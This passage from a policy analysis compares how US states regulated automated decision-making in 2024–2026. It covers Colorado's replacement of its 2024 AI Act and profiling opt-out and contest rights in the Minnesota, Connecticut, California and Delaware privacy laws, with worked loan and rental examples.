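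All of this is consistent with the main finding that lawmakers moved away from broad frameworks towards narrower rules centered on transparency. Bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions made up 11% of the total. Five passed at least one chamber, 19 never got past introduction, and no state enacted a new standalone framework. Substantive duties for high-risk systems came only from amendments to existing laws, such as Connecticut's privacy act, and from rulemaking.

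Going from one such law in 2024 to none in 2025 is a small change on its own. The cuts legislators made to their bills are better evidence. Connecticut's SB 2, a 2025 revival of a bill that had failed the year before, began the session as a broad framework. The state senate passed a version reduced mostly to transparency provisions, and even that did not become law. Texas did enact an AI law, but legislators first narrowed the draft so that a discrimination claim requires intent as well as an adverse outcome, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

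The terms in Colorado's law lasted better than the duties it imposed. Gluck and colleagues trace "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" into a Utah disclosure law and a Montana critical infrastructure law, both sponsored by Republicans. They also compare the new disclosure laws to "notice and choice", the long-standing approach in privacy law under which companies tell people what they do with their data and leave them to act on it. Critics say this puts the burden on consumers, and the same criticism applies to what Colorado did next.

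### How Colorado replaced its Act

A legislative task force reviewed the 2024 Act and reported in February 2025, but an attempt to amend the Act that spring failed. Governor Polis called a special session in August to settle the matter before the Act took effect on February 1, 2026. The bills in that session also stalled, and Senator Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, proposed a delay instead. The legislature moved the effective date to June 30, 2026.

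By mid-October Polis had convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. The group announced unanimous support for a revised framework on March 17, 2026, according to Mintz's *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI*. Rodriguez put most of the group's proposals into SB 26-189, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The 2024 Act was due to take effect less than seven weeks later.

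Federal pressure had grown in the meantime. A presidential executive order in December 2025 criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The working group had published the new framework weeks before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit gave legislators another reason to adopt it.

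### What the 2026 law removed, kept and added

Rice wrote *SB 189* for FPF's members while the bill was pending, comparing the bill with the 2024 Act. Rice's main conclusion was that the bill removed the Act's governance duties and left "limited transparency" for both developers and deployers. The table below follows Rice's comparison.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
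| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Internal safeguards | Risk management program and yearly impact assessment | Compliance records for three years |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required after discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system and nature of the decision | Use of the system and how to learn more |
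| Rights after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, and human review if technically feasible | Explanation of the system's role, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a presumption and an affirmative defense for companies | Attorney general only, with 60 days to cure a violation |

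The chart describes a bill that differs from the final law. Rice lists legal services among the covered areas, but Arnold & Porter, DLA Piper and Mintz all report that the enacted version leaves them out. The other seven areas remain. The chart also shows that the attorney general must allow a 60-day cure period before taking any action. Arnold & Porter explain that under the enacted law, the attorney general can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations.

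Commentators disagree more sharply over "materially influence", the new test of how large a part the technology must play. Rice considered it narrower than "substantial factor", because the output must be a factor "used in making" the decision and more than a trivial one, whereas the old test required only that the output be capable of altering the decision. The law firm Mintz considered the new test broader. It quoted a second part of the definition, absent from Rice's chart, which covers an output that affects the outcome by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

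Each reading fits some cases. If a loan officer receives a score and ignores it, the old test probably covered the system, because the score could have changed the result. The new test probably doesn't, because the officer didn't use the score and it didn't affect the outcome, which supports Rice. But Mintz is right that a human decision-maker offers little protection. The recruiter's ranked list is plainly covered, and reading twenty of the files would not exempt the employer, though it might have in Virginia.

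The law's reach also changed in ways unrelated to this test. To be covered, a system must now process personal data, but it no longer has to infer anything from its inputs. Arnold & Porter therefore expect the law to cover conventional scoring tools and rule-based software that the 2024 Act might have missed. The law now expressly excludes advertising, on which lawmakers were divided in 2024. Rice thought the employment provisions appeared to cover only hiring, but that reading is uncertain because the definition of a consequential decision also mentions compensation.

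### The refused loan under the new law

The finance company with 60 employees that refuses an applicant because of a low credit score will have much less to do. Before the decision, it must tell her that it uses the system and how she can find out more. After the refusal, it must explain the system's role and how she can request further details, including the system's name, the data it used and where that data came from. She can correct mistakes and ask a person to reconsider, as far as is commercially reasonable. The lender can refuse a review more easily under this standard than under the earlier "technically feasible" one, because a review that is possible can still be expensive.

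If the lender had approved the loan at a higher rate, she would have these rights only if that rate was likely to seriously limit her access to credit.

The lender with 40 employees gains little from the repeal of the risk program and impact assessment requirements, because the 2024 Act already excused it from both. It must now keep records for three years, like everyone else.

An applicant who suspects that the system gives lower scores to people like her loses the most. The 2026 law drops the larger lender's annual check, which was the most likely way to uncover such a pattern, and requires no one else to look for it. She can still sue under existing civil rights law, but she would have to find the evidence herself. A lender that fears such a suit may test its system anyway.

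If she does sue, the law divides responsibility between the lender and the software vendor according to fault. The vendor is not liable if the lender used the system in a way the vendor did not intend. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Rice called these provisions novel. They may matter more than the notices because they give a vendor a direct reason to document what its product is for and test it for that use.

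### Rules, litigation and the Federal Trade Commission

The 2026 law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Mintz, the attorney general must adopt rules before then on the notices that follow an adverse decision, and may also clarify "materially influence" with examples and presumptions. In late July 2026, Arnold & Porter still described those rules as forthcoming and advised companies to take part in the rulemaking.

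Rice reported that Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser had said he would not enforce the law until he finished making rules. Weiser said this before the 2026 law passed, and his term ends in January 2027, so companies can't safely assume that his successor will wait.

The xAI case did not settle whether a state may regulate algorithmic discrimination, because the court did not rule on the constitutional claims. xAI, Colorado and the federal government agreed to pause enforcement of the 2024 Act, and the court accepted the pause because the legislature was likely to replace the Act. The 2026 law dropped the duty of care that drew federal criticism, so a challenge to it would need different arguments.

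On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems and took comments until July 31. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FTC argues that the liability provisions in Colorado's law put pressure on developers to alter what their models produce. Doing so could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and federal law might then override the state's. The FTC acknowledged the 2026 changes to Colorado's law but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

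This argument is harder to make against the 2026 law than against the 2024 Act. The 2026 law's liability provisions apply discrimination law that already binds lenders and employers, whether a person or a program makes the decision. If the pressure to avoid a discriminatory result conflicts with Section 5 when a program decides, it presumably also does when a person decides. A policy statement also only gives an agency's view of the law. Striking down a state statute would take a court or Congress, so Arnold & Porter told companies to prepare for the January date.

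## Rights over automated decisions in state privacy laws

While Colorado was replacing its AI law, other states were adding rules on automated decisions to their existing privacy laws. Francis is the main author of FPF's work on these rules. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) updates a November 2024 report and compares the comprehensive privacy laws of nineteen states, which give consumers baseline rights over personal data across most of the economy.

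Eighteen of the nineteen laws share a framework from the Washington Privacy Act, a 2019 Washington State bill. The state never enacted it, largely because lawmakers disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. The eighteen laws cover about 108 million people, and California's separate law covers about 39 million. Francis suggests that other states did not copy California's law because ballot initiatives, amendments and new regulations kept changing it, and mentions lobbying for the Washington framework as another possible cause. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed privacy laws in the first half of 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), which brings the total to 23 states.

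### The right to opt out of profiling

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. Laws that follow the Washington framework typically let consumers opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The phrase comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and state AI bills later used it to define consequential decisions. In the privacy laws, it usually covers most of the same areas as in those bills, along with criminal justice and essential goods and services.

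Some states restrict this right to "solely automated" decisions. Francis writes that it is debatable how much human involvement a decision can have and still count as solely automated, and that this ambiguity may affect a company's incentive to put a human in the loop.

Suppose a property company's software scores rental applicants and rejects anyone below 600. If nobody reviews the rejections, applicants can opt out. If an employee glances at each one and clicks "confirm", the company can argue that the right to opt out no longer applies. The company therefore has a reason to add a token human review, the same evasion that civil society groups feared in AI bills.

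Colorado's regulations address this problem directly. They belong to the Colorado Privacy Act, not the 2024 Act, and they distinguish three levels of human involvement:

- **Solely automated processing:** no human reviews the process or intervenes in it.
- **Human reviewed automated processing:** a person reviews the process but does too little to reach the next level.
- **Human involved automated processing:** a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome.

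A company may refuse an opt-out request only when the decision has the highest level of human involvement, and it must then explain the profiling and the human reviewer's role in it. An employee who clicks "confirm" without thinking doesn't reach that level, so the rental applicant can still opt out. As under Virginia's bill, it would be hard to prove that the employee didn't think about the decision.

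Other states are dropping the word "solely". Connecticut did so in SB 1295, which the governor signed in June 2025 and which took effect on July 1, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026). The right now applies to "any automated decision" with significant effects, including one made on the company's behalf, as Francis and Gia Kim explained in their June 2025 post, *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. They think this probably includes intermediate decisions. Having an employee rubber-stamp the result would therefore help the property company less, though it could still argue that a decision its employee made was not automated at all.

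### Before the decision or after it

An opt-out helps only people who know about the profiling in advance. An applicant who learns of the score from a rejection letter can stop the company from scoring her again, but opting out does not reverse the refusal or get her the reason for it. Francis cites a long-standing criticism that opt-out rights put an unrealistic burden on individuals. Several states let people send an automatic opt-out signal from a browser, but the signal often doesn't cover profiling. Under Vermont's new law, for example, it covers targeted advertising and the sale of data, but people must make a request or appoint an agent to opt out of profiling, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

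A right to contest applies after the decision, when the person knows something went wrong and has a reason to act. But by then, a company that rejected someone's rental application, for example, may have rented the apartment to somebody else.

Minnesota created the first such right in a comprehensive privacy law in May 2024. A person can question the result of the profiling, learn why it led to the decision, and review the data used. If the data was wrong, she can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. The company must also tell her, if feasible, what she might have done to get a different result and what she could do next time.

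Connecticut's SB 1295 created the second. Francis and Kim identify three differences from Minnesota's version: the whole right applies only "if feasible", correction and re-evaluation are available only for housing decisions, and the company doesn't have to advise people on how to get a different result. Francis's December report repeats the last two differences but omits the first, even though it could prevent the right from applying at all.

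The wording of Minnesota's statute suggests a fourth difference. As published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the opt-out covers profiling for "automated decisions", but the right to contest covers profiling for "decisions" of any kind. A Minnesota landlord who reads an applicant's score and personally rejects her therefore seems to owe her an explanation, while a Connecticut landlord could reply that the decision was not automated.

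### A refused apartment and a refused loan

Suppose the property company rejects an applicant because its records confuse her with a former tenant who left owing rent. Separately, a finance company refuses her a loan because its records show a missed payment that belongs to someone else. If both companies and their data are within the scope of both laws, she has these rights:

| After the refusal | Minnesota, either case | Connecticut, apartment | Connecticut, loan |
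|---|---|---|---|
| Question the result, learn the reason and see the data | Yes | If feasible | If feasible |
| Correct the data and have the decision re-evaluated | Yes | If feasible | No |
| Learn how to get a different result | If feasible | No | No |

In the apartment example, the two laws give similar results as long as the software can produce a reason. The property company would find the false debt, remove it and score her again.

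If the company bought a system that nobody there can explain, it still has to give the applicant a reason in Minnesota. Francis and Kim point out that companies therefore have to design their profiling to be explainable. In Connecticut, the company could answer that an explanation isn't feasible, and they argue that this feasibility condition removes any implicit incentive to build systems that can accommodate the right. The applicant could still use her ordinary privacy rights to see and correct her data, but she couldn't make the company decide again.

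The Connecticut loan applicant is in that position even when the software is easy to explain. She can learn about the missed payment and use her ordinary right of correction to remove it, but then she has to reapply. In Minnesota, the finance company would have to re-evaluate its refusal.

If the missed payment was really hers, neither state gives her a right to a new decision. The main difference between the states is then the advice that Minnesota requires. The company might have to tell her that it would have approved $6,000 instead of $10,000, or that six months of on-time payments would raise her score enough. She could often infer such advice from a clear reason, but she could not learn from a reason like "insufficient credit history" how much history would be enough.

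Exemptions make the loan example less typical than the apartment example. Both states exempt banks, insurers, and data already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That data may include most of what a borrower tells a finance company. State privacy laws also commonly exempt data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit reports and many tenant screening reports. The property company in the apartment example used its own records, so it couldn't easily rely on that exemption.

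Minnesota's stronger right also applies to fewer companies. The state exempts small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, which Francis notes typically includes companies with fewer than 500 employees. Connecticut now covers companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers. It also covers almost any company that handles sensitive data, unless the data is used only to complete a payment. Sensitive data includes financial account numbers and log-ins, so a finance company with 60 employees could be exempt in Minnesota but covered in Connecticut.

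Francis identifies another gap in how these laws cover employment. They count decisions about job opportunities as significant, but outside California they exclude employee data from their definitions of personal data. It is therefore unclear how far a rejected job applicant can use either right.

### What Connecticut shares with Colorado's 2024 Act

Francis and Kim compare Connecticut's "if feasible" condition to the 2024 Act's appeal right, which required human review only "if technically feasible". They also find Connecticut's new impact assessments largely consistent with those in the 2024 Act.

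A Connecticut company must write an impact assessment if it uses profiling to make a significant decision. The duty applies only to processing activities created on or after August 1, 2026. Connecticut now enforces many of the requirements that Colorado repealed before they took effect.

The assessment only has to contain what the company reasonably knows or can obtain, and Francis and Kim ask whether this obliges a company to run tests that would reveal more. If it doesn't, a finance company that has never compared approval rates between ethnic groups could truthfully say it knows of no disparity. They also doubt the requirement to list "any" metrics, which has the same weakness as in Colorado.

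They also ask how the new document fits with the data protection assessments Connecticut already required for risky processing. One assessment can cover several similar activities, but the law is unclear on whether a company subject to both requirements needs one document or two. The doubt about testing matters more than this question, which is mostly about paperwork, because it determines whether the assessment can reveal anything new.

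Other parts of SB 1295 encourage bias testing without requiring it. The law now lets companies use personal data internally to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Francis and Kim add that evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, may be relevant if the attorney general accuses a company of unlawful discrimination, so a failure to test could count against the company.

### California's rules on automated decision-making technology

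California regulates automated decisions through its privacy agency, which finalized rules in September 2025 for what it calls automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Francis and Gluck (2025) explain the rules in detail in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*.

ADMT is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the company uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision.

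This is narrower than the "substantially facilitate" test in the agency's earlier drafts. According to *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum had asked the agency to clarify that test. The agency then replaced it. The final rules exempt calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools unless they replace human decision-making.

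Francis and Gluck write that, after the change, the rules set a relatively high bar for human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the rules apply only when the human role is "essentially removed or rudimentary". The definition supports the first description better. A loan officer who understands a credit score and can overrule it, but never looks at the rest of the file, has more than a rudimentary role and still seems to fail the definition's test for human involvement.

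The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They leave out insurance, legal services and essential government services, all of which the 2024 Act covered, and they expressly exclude advertising. But they apply much more broadly to the workplace than other privacy laws do, covering hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal.

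Before using ADMT for one of these decisions, a company must give notice of its specific purpose for using it, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how it uses that output. The notice must also explain the rights to opt out and to get access, and how the company will decide about people who opt out, but it can leave out trade secrets. Francis and Gluck expect companies that buy "black box" systems to have trouble, because they must explain the system even if the vendor won't. They suggest that companies may have to write this duty into their contracts.

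A company that receives an opt-out request after it has started processing must stop within 15 business days. It can't demand proof of identity as a condition, and must wait a year before asking the person to change her mind. But the rules let a company refuse opt-outs in three situations:

- It offers an appeal to a person who understands the output and can overturn the decision.
- It uses ADMT solely to assess someone's ability to do a job or an educational program when deciding on hiring or admission, without unlawful discrimination.
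- It uses ADMT solely to assign work or set pay, without unlawful discrimination.

A landlord can therefore choose between letting applicants opt out of the software and letting them appeal the decision. Francis and Gluck note that the rules don't set qualifications for the person who hears the appeal. They write that companies can keep using ADMT for hiring and work assignments if they have both a nondiscriminatory purpose and a meaningful appeal process. But their own list treats these as separate exceptions, so an employer relying on the hiring exception apparently needs no appeal process.

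If a recruiter reads only the top twenty of 200 applications ranked by software, the software seems to have rejected the other 180 applicants without human involvement. The employer should have given them a notice. But under an exception, it didn't have to let them opt out if it used the ranking only to assess their ability to do the job and did not unlawfully discriminate. No such exception applies to dismissals and demotions, so an employer that automates those must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

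The rejected applicants can still use the right to access. The employer must explain in plain language why it used the software, how the software processed their information, how the output was used in the decision, and what part any human had in it. If a company has used ADMT on the same person more than four times in a year, it can give a summary instead of explaining each use. The right to access doesn't entitle applicants to a re-evaluation, even if the data was wrong.

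California's Civil Rights Council has separate employment rules that apply when a system influences or supports a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. They would probably cover the ranking for all 200 applicants. The privacy rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies already using ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. Companies that start using it later must comply before they begin.

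### Delaware and other changes in 2026

Delaware's governor signed HB 380, which amends the state's privacy law, on September 2, 2026. According to *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis that the organization lists among Francis's posts, the amendments take effect on January 1, 2027 and widen the profiling opt-out to cover automated decisions, not only solely automated ones.

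Delaware regulates "reports" instead of adopting Minnesota's right to contest. A report is a communication of personal data, including a score or recommendation, that one company gives another for use in a significant decision. Suppose a staffing agency sends a warehouse operator an automated rating of a worker, based on the agency's own shift records, and the operator turns the worker down. The agency's contract must require the operator to tell the worker about the refusal, describe the data it relied on, and offer human review. The exceptions for feasibility and the worker's best interest closely resemble those in Colorado's 2024 Act.

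When a worker asks, the agency has 30 days to provide the data it holds about them, the source of any data used in profiling, and the names of everyone who received a report about them in the past 24 months. The agency must also let the worker correct mistakes, but the law sets no deadline for corrections.

These duties protect any resident of Delaware, including workers and job applicants, so they fill part of the employment gap that Francis described in December. But they apply only when one company passes a report to another, so they don't cover the property company that scores applicants from its own records. The rules also exempt consumer reports that comply with the FCRA.

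Vermont's privacy law, signed in June 2026 and taking effect in 2028, copies Connecticut's right to contest, including the feasibility condition and the housing limit. Connecticut amended its own law again in May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* reports no change to the right to contest, but the law firm Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) mentions new rules for certain employment-related processing and profiling decisions, so the position of Connecticut's workers may have changed.

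### Evidence of use

Minnesota's right has been in force the longest, since July 2025. When the law took effect, its legislative author called the right to question profiling one of its unique provisions, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025). The attorney general's office also explains the right on a public page, *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)*, and provides a template letter for using it.

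The letter asks the company to reply within 45 days with a full explanation of its reasons, a copy of the data, and advice on how to get a different result. It also asks the company to review the outcome, but the statute requires re-evaluation only when the data was inaccurate, so a company could answer the rest of the letter and decline the review.

There are no known public figures on how many people have sent the letter or what companies replied, and no known enforcement cases over a refusal to honor the right. Francis reports that the first lawsuit under any comprehensive privacy law, which Texas brought against the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025, concerned the collection and use of drivers' location and behavior data for insurance. It did not involve a consumer's attempt to contest a decision.

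The lack of cases is weak evidence that the rights don't work, because most of them are very new. Connecticut's has applied for five months, and companies don't yet have to honor California's. But enforcement under the Washington framework usually depends entirely on the attorney general, since these laws don't let individuals sue. A Minnesota applicant whose landlord ignores the letter can complain to the attorney general's office, but can't sue the landlord under the privacy law.
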